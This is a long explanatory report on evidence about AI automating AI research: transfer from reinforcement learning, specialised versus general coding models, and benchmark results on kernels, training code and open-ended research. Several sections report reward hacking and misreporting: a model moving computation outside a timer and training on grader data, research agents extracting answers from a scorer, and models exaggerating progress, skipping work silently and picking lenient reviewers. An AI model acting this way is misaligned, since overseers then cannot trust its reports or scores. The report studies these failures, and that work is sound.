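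The last row of the table may be the most useful for AI R&D. When half the prompts were chat, the model got 87% of the full chat-training gain on AlpacaEval 2 and 95% on Arena-Hard, and lost almost nothing in mathematics. This fits Greenblatt's guess that companies combine transfer with a little training on realistic tasks. It also fits Patel's view that practice has to include the task itself, because the model needed some chat prompts and a grader for them.

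It is still unclear where a grader for research decisions would come from. People can compare two chatbot answers in a minute, so developers were able to collect enough preferences to train a reward model. Comparing two plans for a month-long training run is far harder. *RLVE* (2025), which presents 400 hand-built checkable environments, describes building environments for uncheckable work, such as creative writing and in-depth research reports, as an open research problem.

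### Specialised models against general ones

If training in one domain does little to improve others, companies should get the best results by building a separate model for each job. In 2019, Eric Drexler predicted that AI would develop as many specialised services. Part of this prediction can now be tested by comparing models tuned for a single field with general models released at about the same time.

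Programming contests offer the clearest comparison. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) covers three of the company's systems. The first, o1, is a general reasoning model. The second, o1-ioi, is a version of o1 made for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. It received extra RL on hard programming problems, and engineers designed a procedure that generated thousands of candidate programs, grouped those that behaved alike and chose which to submit. The third, o3, is a later general model that used neither this procedure nor any other strategy designed for coding. The table gives their ratings on Codeforces, a contest website, based on simulated contests.

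| System | Rating | Percentile among human contestants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without reasoning training | 808 | 11 |
| o1 | 1673 | 89 |
| o1-ioi, with extra coding practice only | 1807 | 93 |
| o1-ioi, with the full hand-built procedure | 2214 | 98 |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8 |

The extra coding practice added 134 points, and the hand-built procedure added another 407. The move from o1 to o3 added 1,051. o3 also beat the specialised system on the 2024 olympiad problems, where a gold medal needed about 360 points out of 600. The specialised system scored 213 under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, and o3 scored 396.

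OpenAI's researchers also saw o3 develop by itself part of what engineers had built for o1-ioi. When it was hard to tell whether a fast program was right, o3 would write a slow but simple one and compare their outputs. In this case, a general training method produced a strategy that people had previously supplied by hand, which supports Greenblatt's expectation that systems will pick up good working habits from varied practice.

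o3's win over the specialist isn't a clean test of transfer. OpenAI gave o3 much more RL than it gave o1, and the version of o3 that attempted the olympiad problems also had newer training data. If much of the extra RL consisted of programming problems, o3 beat the specialist because it had more training in the same domain. The comparison also lacks a version of o3 specialised for contests, which might have beaten the general one. OpenAI reports that o3 solved 22.8 percentage points more of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified than o1 did, so its gains weren't confined to contests. But more RL on software could explain that too.

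In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) found that specialised training helped a small model much more than a large one. They collected 22,000 contest problems and used them to specialise models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. With a single attempt at the 2025 olympiad problems, the small model's score rose from 21.7% to 48.5% of the available points, passing the unspecialised large model's 45.5%. Specialisation raised the large model's score only to 50.7%.

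Part of that difference comes from the training, since the small model received several times as many examples and was also trained with RL. Ficek and colleagues mainly credit the large model's stronger starting point. General models from other companies still did better with one attempt, with DeepSeek V4 Pro scoring 56.8% and GLM 5.2 scoring 66.0%.

Most of the small model's improvement came from imitation. Training on 1.2 million worked solutions raised its score from 21.7% to 46.7%, and RL then added 1.8 points. RL without the worked solutions added only 3.2 points to the original model. The solutions came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a stronger general model, so specialising in this case meant copying its skill in one field into a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

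Repeated attempts with feedback raised the score more than specialisation did. The large model's specialised version scored 304 of 600 points with one attempt, about 31 more than the original. It scored 502 when it could submit programs, see which parts earned points and try again, within the contest's submission limit. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, had already reached the gold-medal standard on the same problems with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model, by generating many solutions and choosing among them.

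Specialisation can still matter at the highest level of performance. Ficek and colleagues tuned a version of the large model specifically for the 2026 olympiad and ran it during the contest, before the problems became public. It scored 535.4 points, compared with 498.3 for the best human contestant. The run was unofficial, and the organisers did not supervise it. The result also doesn't show whether a stronger general model would have scored as well with the same procedure.

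For AI R&D, these comparisons suggest that a specialised kernel writer could be very useful for a while and cheap to run, but may not stay ahead of the next general model for long. They provide little evidence about savants in this debate's sense, because a general model can overtake a specialist in programming when its developers train it harder on programming, without getting better at judging which experiment to run.

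### Why small models may mislead

These experiments make transfer look stronger than it would be in a leading system, partly because a small base model has many untapped abilities that a little training of any kind brings out. In the experiments of Yin and colleagues, training on 1,000 chat prompts produced more than half of the MATH500 gain that 5,000 prompts did, and all of the HumanEval gain. Such quick improvement suggests that training brought out abilities the model already had. A company's newest model has already had a great deal of RL, so further training has to teach it something new.

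Other features of these experiments make transfer look weaker. A model that practises only one thing may forget others, and companies don't train that way. Yang and colleagues found that a model's science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4% when it was trained on mathematics after science. When they mixed mathematics, science and logic problems in one run, the model scored 40.0% on science and 95.4% on logic, compared with 38.3% and 88.1% for models trained only on science or only on logic. Its mathematics score was slightly lower, at 80.4% instead of 82.8%. The damage in single-domain experiments may therefore come mostly from their design.

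Training on varied tasks may also produce transfer that training in any single domain cannot. *SPADE* (2026) reviews several projects in which models generalised better as the number and variety of training environments grew. In one, a model trained on 3,255 automatically generated command-line tasks improved on a separate benchmark of such tasks. The tests in these projects are usually similar to the training tasks. But if the trend continues over thousands of environments in dozens of fields, an experiment with 5,000 mathematics problems would show very little of the resulting transfer.

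The effect of model size on transfer is unclear. Hu and colleagues compared larger and smaller versions of the same models and found that the larger ones gained more in their own domains without a matching gain elsewhere. They also found that the gap between trained and untrained domains widened during training, then levelled off. Yin and colleagues got similar results with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. These results don't support the idea that transfer grows with scale, but they cover a narrow range of scales. A single run by Yin and colleagues took about three hours on eight graphics chips.

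The controlled studies also don't test the transfer that AI R&D would need. None of them trains a model to write kernels or speed up small training runs and then has it choose between two expensive experiments. An AI company could test this by training two copies of a strong model on the same varied mixture, leaving research decisions out of both, and giving only one a large amount of extra practice on kernels and small experiments. It could then have both copies predict the results of past large experiments that neither had seen. If the copy with extra practice did clearly better, that would be better evidence for Greenblatt's view than anything now public, while a tie would count against it.

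Released models give much weaker evidence of transfer. Claude has become better at playing Pokémon, for example, and a notice on the livestream where it plays has stated that it never trained on any Pokémon game. If that is right, other training must have helped. But outsiders can't see what that training was, and it may have included dozens of similar games.

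## AI results on research tasks with fast, automatic scoring

Greenblatt and his critics agree that AI systems should do best on tasks where a program can score each attempt within minutes. Results on these tasks show how well AI systems perform at their best and whether quick scoring is enough to produce strong performance, but they can't settle the dispute about the rest of AI R&D.

### Speeding up training code

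Anthropic gives each model it releases the same task. The model receives code that trains a small language model using only CPUs, and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the original correctness checks. It repeatedly edits, runs and times the code. The score is the average speed-up over the starting code. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

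| Model | Date | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.9× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52× |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 70× |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 69× |

Clark's *Automating AI Research* gives 30× for Opus 4.6. Anthropic later fixed a bug that had limited how much text the model could keep in view, reran the test, and got 34×.

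In eleven months, Claude went from falling short of the researcher's 4× speed-up to reaching thirteen times that figure. This ratio exaggerates the difference in skill, because improvements to code multiply. A 4× speed-up amounts to doubling the speed twice, and Mythos Preview doubled it nearly six times. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training runs. It considers comparisons between models, and with a person, on the same code more informative than the multiple itself.

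The original task became too easy to show the difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 5. Scores stopped rising between the two models, perhaps because little waste remained in the code. Anthropic then added a harder version, which starts from code that already contains optimisations. Opus 5 made that code 14.2 times as fast, and Mythos 5 made it 8.4 times as fast.

### Kernels, robots, forecasts and compilers

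Anthropic also tests its models on several other AI R&D tasks and estimates how long a person would need to reach certain scores. The table combines results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 with those Anthropic published for Mythos Preview in April. A compiler translates code into instructions a machine can run.

| Task and score | Estimate for a person | Opus 4.5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
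|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, best speed-up | 200× in 8 hours, 300× in 40 | 252× | 399× | 431× | 449× |
| Training code, average speed-up | 4× in 4 to 8 hours | 17× | 52× | 70× | 69× |
| Controlling a four-legged robot with RL, best score | 12 in 4 hours | 19.5 | 30.9 | 29.6 | 31.3 |
| Forecasting a time series, error (lower is better) | 5.3 in 40 hours | 5.71 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 5.68 |
| Compiler, share of complex tests passed | 90% in 40 hours | 69% | 77% | 85% | 81% |

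On the kernel task, Claude Opus 5 does better than a person would in a full working week. Anthropic estimates that a person would make the kernel 4 times as fast in one hour, 200 times as fast in eight hours and 300 times as fast in forty. Between eight and forty hours, five times as much work gives only a further 1.5-fold speedup. If that pattern continued, a person would need about 200 hours to match Opus 5. This is a rough extrapolation from two estimates, and the chip's limits might stop the person sooner.

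The human baseline for training code stops at a 4× speedup, so it doesn't show how much of Claude's lead a researcher would close in a week. By the kernel estimates, a person can reach 4× on kernels in an hour, and that result is almost no guide to what they could reach in a day.

Kernel scores depend on both the model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and organises its attempts. Opus 4.6 reached a 190× speed-up with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427× with an experimental one, a bigger improvement than the one from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 with the standard scaffold. Anthropic counts only the best speed-up on this task, which is reasonable because timing the kernels shows which of many attempts is fastest.

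AI models don't always beat people on research tasks with fast, automatic scoring. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 both passed a smaller share of compiler tests than Anthropic expects a person to pass after forty hours. In forecasting, Mythos 5 beat the level expected of a person after forty hours, but Opus 5 missed it and did about as badly as Opus 4.5 had eight months earlier, even though Opus 5 had set a record on kernels. Some of this variation is probably noise, since Opus 4.6 also did worse than Opus 4.5 on the compiler and, with the standard scaffold, on kernels.

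Wei lists low noise among the properties that make a task verifiable. This may explain the forecasting result, because a forecasting method can fit past data well and still predict badly. The compiler result is harder to explain, because a compiler's tests should produce clear results quickly. But a compiler has many parts that must work together, so the size and complexity of a job may matter as much as the speed of its tests.

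Anthropic used to treat failure on these tasks as evidence that a model couldn't speed up AI research much. Recent models pass most of them, so Anthropic no longer relies on them when it assesses risk. In July, mainly from using Opus 5 in its own work, it judged that the model was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic still considered the newer model far from replacing them. Claude evidently became strong at kernels and training code well before it could do the rest of the job comparably well.

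### Cheating and lucky measurements

In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview twice engaged in reward hacking of a kind the company had not seen from earlier models. In the training-code task, it moved the computation into a function the timer did not cover, so the timed part only had to look up the answer. In the forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic excluded attempts with problems like these from the final scores, and people checked the highest-scoring attempts.

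Anthropic's staff saw a less obvious problem when they asked Mythos Preview to make a program run faster. After it finished the real optimisation, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning the same code to get a faster time by chance. Its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded an unusually fast run of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, a supposed gain of about 1.4%.

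A careful engineer would have reported the median. The model failed to judge which result to trust, even though the feedback was as quick and objective as it could be. Quick feedback does not automatically produce this skill, which is part of research taste.

### Reproducing, competing and post-training

Other automatically scored benchmarks are closer to a researcher's daily work. CORE-Bench tests whether a system can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Clark writes that the best system scored about 21.5% on the hardest tasks in September 2024 and 95.5% in December 2025. MLE-Bench uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. The top score rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026.

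AI systems did less well at post-training. In PostTrainBench, an agent receives a small open model and must raise its score on a given benchmark. The overall result is the average across four small models and seven benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, code, science and health. By April 2026, the top agents scored between 25% and 28%, while versions post-trained by the models' own developers scored 51%.

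This fits the expectation that AI's advantage shrinks as feedback slows. But PostTrainBench also uses a much stronger human baseline. Anthropic compares kernels with what one person could do in forty hours, while PostTrainBench uses the finished work of professional teams, who presumably had much more time and computing power. Stronger models have also appeared since April.

Outside testers tried an early version of Mythos Preview on an unpublished machine-learning task, which the model was less likely to have practised on. It rediscovered four of the five key insights behind the solution, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated from people's results on a simplified version that an experienced research engineer would need between several days and a week to find, build and test those four. The model had too little time to run many experiments, so it might have done better with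 more time.

The testers thought the task might be especially easy to verify because it had a narrow scope, a clear signal of success and fairly fast feedback. Even so, the model failed to find the fifth insight, partly because it was poor at judging the quality of its own ideas, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

### Software projects that last for weeks

MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, comes close to testing Greenblatt's forecast for long, easily checked software projects. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026), the benchmark lets AI systems code without help for weeks at a time to rebuild real programs from scratch, some with tens of thousands of lines of code. The best model had scored 56% by then.

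Few projects of this size have a clearer target, since the original program shows what the copy should do. A score of 56% therefore leaves much room for improvement even under favourable conditions, but it also shows that systems can now do a substantial amount of work on projects that would take a person a long time. The score isn't a time horizon, so it doesn't confirm or refute Greenblatt's April estimate.

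Anthropic makes a larger claim for Claude Fable 5.2, which it released in November 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company said that a team of agents running an earlier version of the model had moved one of its critical services from Python to Rust, and that the service now starts about 26 times faster and is more reliable. Engineers can check a rewrite more easily than a new design because they can compare its behaviour with that of the original. Some of the extra speed may come from Rust itself, which usually produces faster programs than Python.

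Anthropic also said that about 1,000 agents had formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, with limited human help. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents didn't need to find the main ideas. The project required an enormous amount of precise work that a computer could reliably check, and both Greenblatt and Patel would expect AI systems to excel at that. Companies choose which demonstrations to announce, so these two announcements don't show how often similar projects fail.

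### Giving a research question a score

In tests on kernels and software, people choose the problem and decide in advance how to score it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tried to do the same with an open question in AI safety. They asked how developers could train a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one. The question matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

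Their weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and their strong model had 4 billion. In the main task, a model sees two chatbot answers and predicts which one people prefer. The strong model learns from the weak model's predictions, which contain many mistakes. If W is the weak model's test result, S is the strong model's result after training on correct answers, and P is its result with the method under test, the score is:

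performance gap recovered = (P − W) / (S − W)

A method scores 0 if it does no better than the weak model and 1 if it does as well as training the strong model on correct answers. Suppose the weak model got 60% of test questions right and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct answers. A score of 0.23 would then mean getting 64.6% right, and a score of 0.97 would mean getting 79.4% right.

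Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, proposing ideas, training models and sharing their findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 combined hours of work that cost about $18,000. One of the agents' simpler methods trained the strong model first on the half of the examples the weak model was most confident about, then on all of them. It scored 0.68, about three times the best human result.

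The comparison favoured the agents. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent a combined 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The researchers tuned existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were gradually practising on the test data. This makes 0.97 an unreliable measure of how much better the agents were at research, though the extra hours alone are unlikely to explain so large a difference.

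The score also depended partly on people, who gave each of the nine agents a different, loosely worded research direction. When Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, progressed more slowly and finished with a lower score. Having Claude generate many specific ideas in advance worked much worse than giving vague directions, partly because the ideas were too similar and partly because many sounded good but failed.

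Wen and colleagues suggest that, if research taste is judged only by results, trying diverse ideas might substitute for it. Someone who tries many different ideas and keeps the best doesn't need to know beforehand which one will work. This is plausible when each trial takes little time and compute, as in their study, where each training run took less than two hours. It is much less plausible for decisions about the largest training runs.

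The agents could work out why an experiment had failed, rather than just trying things at random. Wen and colleagues compared them with an evolutionary search, which changes ideas and selects among them using only their scores. The search might abandon a whole approach because of a bad setting, whereas an agent could read the training logs, find the cause and run the experiment again. These tests were preliminary, and the comparison was not validated at full scale, but skill at diagnosing failures should be useful well beyond this one problem.

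### Results that didn't carry over

The agents found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In a mathematics version of the task, where the model had to judge whether solutions were right, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct. In a coding version, they ran the programs to see which worked, although they were supposed to learn from the weak model's judgments. They also extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose.

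None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Wen and colleagues had also included harder questions to catch methods that relied on shortcuts, but some shortcuts worked on those too. The researchers used only the chat version for the main experiment because it was the hardest to cheat on.

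The researchers then tested two of the agents' ideas on the mathematics and coding versions, allowing changes to settings but not to the methods. The best idea worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained judgments, which were much weaker on code.

The researchers also tried one of the agents' better methods, which had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they adapted the method badly, since they tried only the simplest way of getting the larger model's opinion. One method on one model can't show how often such findings fail at full scale, but it does show that a score on a small problem can be a poor guide to what a company needs, so someone has to check.

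Wen and colleagues conclude that the main constraint on this sort of research is shifting from coming up with ideas and testing them to designing good evaluations. This supports Greenblatt's claim that AI systems can do a great deal of research once the results can be scored. But the researchers needed judgment to design the score, watch for cheating and decide which results to test at full scale, and Patel and Lambert doubt that practice on scored tasks will teach these skills.

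### Quick feedback or heavy practice?

The results so far don't show whether Claude is good at writing kernels because the feedback is fast or because companies train models to write them. Fast feedback and targeted training usually occur together, as Wei's law would suggest. Clark notes that researchers have already fine-tuned open models to write GPU kernels, and that Meta uses language models to produce kernels for its own systems.

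If fast feedback is the main cause, AI will keep lagging in subdomains with slow feedback until somebody finds a quick substitute for the real result. If training effort is the main cause, a company could improve its models in some of those subdomains by investing more in training, and its priorities would determine where its models are strong. Claude's weak compiler results suggest that fast feedback isn't sufficient, but they don't show how much Anthropic trains on compilers.

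Cybersecurity offers limited evidence of how models perform on tasks they weren't directly trained for. Many cybersecurity tasks can be scored quickly and automatically. For example, a model may have to exploit a known flaw in a browser, and a program checks whether the attack worked. Anthropic says that it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks and that the model's skill in them probably comes from general improvement. Opus 5 still did better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It was also better at finding flaws but remained far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

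If Anthropic's account is right, training on other work produced a gain in security, a field the company had not targeted. This is evidence of transfer, but only between similar tasks, because finding a security flaw is much like debugging, and companies train their models heavily on code.

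## AI results on open-ended research and research judgement

Claude's best results on kernels and training code came from tasks where a timer or a set of tests measured its performance. Greenblatt expects AI systems to also be good at research whose results arrive late or need an expert to judge them. There is less evidence about that kind of research. The evidence bears on whether AI systems' judgement is improving, and whether it is improving as fast as their execution, meaning their skill at carrying out work that someone else has defined. These are separate questions because a system could get better at choosing experiments while its ability to run them improves even faster.

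### Choosing the next step in an investigation

Anthropic has tested one small kind of research judgement. It collected sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing or why a model did badly on a benchmark. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher followed a direction that led the work astray for a while. It then showed several Claude models only what had happened up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher chose the better next step.

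Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won at 51% of the 129 moments. Mythos Preview won at 64% in April 2026, or about 17 more moments. With a sample of this size, chance could shift either figure by about eight points in either direction, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic chose moments at which it already knew the researcher had gone wrong, so the 51% doesn't mean that Opus 4.5 was as good as the researchers. A weaker chess player shown only a stronger player's mistakes would often suggest better moves, but would still lose the games. Anthropic acknowledges that the test is not a like-for-like comparison of models with people, and uses the researcher's choice as a fixed baseline for comparing one model with the next.

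Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, and there the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The models' overall win rate would depend on how often researchers go astray, which the test doesn't measure. If detours and strong moves were equally common, a model that won 64% of the comparisons at detours and 20% at strong moves would win 42% overall. It would win half only if about two-thirds of the researchers' decisions were detours. The 20% may also understate the models' judgement, since a model that suggests the same strong move as the researcher can hardly beat it.

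Using Claude as the judge limits the result further. The judge had evidence that the researcher's direction had failed, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so the judge had to guess whether it would have worked. A sensible-sounding idea that would also have failed could still win. The judge may also favour reasoning that resembles its own. Anthropic used the strong moves to check for this, and the 20% result shows that the judge doesn't automatically favour the models' suggestions, though a milder preference could remain. A preference that was equal for all models would raise every score without changing the trend, but newer models may also be better at making a suggestion sound convincing.

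The test is reasonable evidence that Claude is getting better at making small decisions within an investigation, a different skill from choosing a research direction for the next year. These decisions cover the next hour or so of work and often involve problems, such as a crashing run, where the right answer is obvious once somebody finds it.

The test also cannot show that judgement is keeping up with execution. Between the same two models, the average speed-up on Anthropic's training-code task rose from 16.5× to 52×, and there is no sensible way to convert the test's 13-percentage-point gain into a speed-up. It is easier to compare each skill with human performance. On the training-code task, Opus 4.5 had already far exceeded Anthropic's estimate for a skilled researcher, but at choosing the next step it was only level with researchers, at moments picked because those researchers had made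 mistakes.

### Sessions without a clear specification

Anthropic also tracks how often Claude succeeds in its staff's coding sessions. It sorts the sessions into trivial, routine and substantial tasks, and open-ended problems, where there is no clear specification and the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. A Claude judge counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. Staff also corrected Claude or took over from it less and less often over the year to May 2026.

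The rise from about 26% to 76% in half a year doesn't necessarily settle both questions in Greenblatt's favour, because an open-ended problem can still be easy to verify. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude worked through the running jobs, changed one setting at a time, and found the obscure debugging option responsible. This took about two hours, when it would normally take a person two or three days. Claude needed judgement to decide where to look, but it could test each guess and get a clear answer within minutes. Greenblatt says models do best on this kind of task, because they can check their own work as they go.

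The measure has other weaknesses. Staff decide which tasks to give the agents, and Anthropic notes that changes in staff's work can move the rates in the short term. People may also correct an agent less often because they trust it more. And a judge that reads only the session can't count mistakes found later.

Code quality is a better example of a slow result, because it becomes clear only when other engineers try to change the code. Many of Anthropic's staff, though not all, believed that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and roughly as good by June 2026. Greenblatt, who worked with Claude models on very large projects in the spring, still listed low code quality among their main weaknesses. The staff's view is only an opinion, but it comes from people who have to work with the code, and it suggests that Claude has nearly caught up in at least one ability with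 delayed feedback.

### Two unpublished research questions

Answering a research question from beginning to end is a much harder test of judgement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced shadow evaluations, in which an AI agent gets the central question of a strong research paper that is not yet public and writes its own paper on it. The original paper's authors then review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

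They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The Personas paper concerns the characters that language models can take on and how well developers can control them. The TabPFN paper concerns models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data differ from what such a model assumes. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on running AI models, and further credit for graphics chips. It could start other agents, including one that reviewed drafts as a conference referee, and send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

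The authors rejected both papers and were confident in their decisions.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did the engineering well, searching the literature, running hundreds of experiments and fixing almost every technical problem they met. When four rented machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the fault to a missing directory. People had to fix only one bug, in the software that ran the agents. They also extended the deadline by a day and asked the agents to rewrite their papers more clearly. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

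The agents also started well. The literature reviews impressed both reviewers, who said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. The Personas agent produced a minor finding that interested the reviewers. Earlier work had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

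The agents' problems began when they had to interpret their results. They tested reasonable hypotheses on small datasets, often handwritten or generated, and dropped any that failed these weak tests. Because they tried their most ambitious idea first, they were left with their least interesting one. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, none of which worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

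The agents also settled on an approach too soon. The Personas agent had planned to explore for 42 hours and compare three methods. After five hours, with some basic positive results from the first method, it ignored the other two. Kirgis and colleagues had tried to prevent this by telling the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a reviewing agent agreed that they had done enough. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed course afterwards.

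More time or money would probably not have helped. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although they could see the balance and had instructions to use it. They were at a disadvantage because the people who wrote the original papers had months rather than days, but the agents stopped early, so the deadline doesn't explain their results. Their papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

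The agents' use of criticism matters most for the wider dispute. Over about 15 rounds of revision, the referee agent never accepted a draft. Its final reviews raised many of the same objections as the human experts. For example, it noticed that the Personas agent had hand-picked the personality traits it studied. But it mixed the serious objections with many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They answered criticism of the design by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they should have redesigned the experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

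Kirgis and colleagues see a gap between producing research and judging it. If an AI reviewer can reliably recognise good research, a company could use it to score attempts and train models on open-ended work, which would remove the main obstacle that Patel and Lambert describe. But both of the agents' papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right about them. A fairer test would mix the agents' papers with good and mediocre ones by people and see whether the AI reviewer could rank them by quality.

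Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own way of answering the same questions, which may have made them harsher. But the flaws were not subtle, and when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the company's own agent software, they found nearly all the same failures. Nobody has published the same test on the stronger models released since.

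The result shows a wide gap between execution and judgement in the models of mid-2026, but not whether the gap is growing, because the two models were released close together. It also doesn't show how much AI companies depend on open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress comes from it and how much from hill climbing on well-defined measures, where Greenblatt is most optimistic.

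### Steady progress that looks like failure

Rejection is a crude measure because a model could improve a great deal before its first acceptance. One researcher showed how this can happen by asking 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 AI safety paper. In the experiment, two AI debaters argue over which digit an image shows, one defending the truth and the other a lie. They take turns revealing pixels to a judge, which picks a winner after seeing only six. A correct program has to train the judge and run the debate, with debaters that look ahead by simulating many possible continuations.

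The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct program and counted how many each attempt met, with three attempts per model.

| Models | Typical result |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Starts on a digit classifier and soon gets lost |
| GPT-3.5 | Defines the classifier correctly but fails at other parts, for example by having the debaters move at random |
| GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo | No working debate; GPT-4 Turbo leaves the hardest parts as empty placeholders |
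| GPT-4o | Placeholders, or mistakes in how the debaters look ahead |
| o1 | A genuine search and debate in one of three attempts |
| GPT-4.1, o3 | Mostly correct, with subtle errors |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 | Mostly successful; all three GPT-5.6 attempts succeed |

When attempts are graded pass or fail, almost all of them fail until GPT-5, and the ability then seems to appear all at once. But the number of requirements met rises from GPT-3.5 onwards. A small error can be enough to make an attempt fail. In one of the later errors, a missing minus sign made the liar help the truth-teller, so the two were no longer competing in the debate.

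Much of the apparent jump follows from multiplying probabilities. If a model has the same chance *p* of meeting each of the 14 requirements, and the requirements are independent, its chance of meeting them all is *p*¹⁴. That is 4% when *p* is 0.8, 23% when it is 0.9, 49% when it is 0.95 and 87% when it is 0.99. In real programs the requirements depend on one another, but on any long task where one mistake is enough to fail, small gains in reliability at each step still produce large gains in the success rate.

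The researcher also concluded that the task would have looked unsuitable for RL in 2023, but only because every attempt was so far from correct that a grader would have had almost nothing to grade. Some tasks that people now call unverifiable may look more checkable once models produce attempts worth checking.

This is a good reason not to treat the two NeurIPS rejections as evidence that research judgement has stalled, but it is much weaker evidence that judgement is improving. The models were reproducing a published experiment, which they may have read about in training. The researcher could write the 14 requirements only because the original paper had already established what a correct result looks like, and someone grading a new research idea has no such list. Shadow evaluations could come closer to testing judgement, since the original authors could list the main decisions a good answer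 needs and give credit for each. The same questions would then show partial progress from one model to the next, provided the papers were kept out of the newer models' training data.

### Work that looks better than it is

When work is hard to check, AI can also appear to make more progress than it has. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Greenblatt reports that the models he used, mostly Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, exaggerated what they had done, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published paper and run some extra tests, it often skipped large parts of the project without saying so in its report. If he then asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it immediately admitted that it hadn't.

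These problems were worst on large, difficult tasks that a program couldn't easily check. Work on these tasks often felt productive at first, and he realised only later how little the model had achieved. He thought the models barely tried on the tasks that were hardest to check, such as conceptual writing. He thinks this happens because RL on hard-to-check tasks rewards work that looks good to the grader. A model that skips the part where it might visibly fail, and doesn't report skipping it, can score better than one that tries and fails.

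Using a second AI as a reviewer helped only partly. Agents that chose their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to lenient reviews. Reviewers sometimes wrongly concluded from the reports that the work had succeeded, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Runs that involved cheating often achieved less but looked better, so the reviewers' ratings could be a poor guide to progress.

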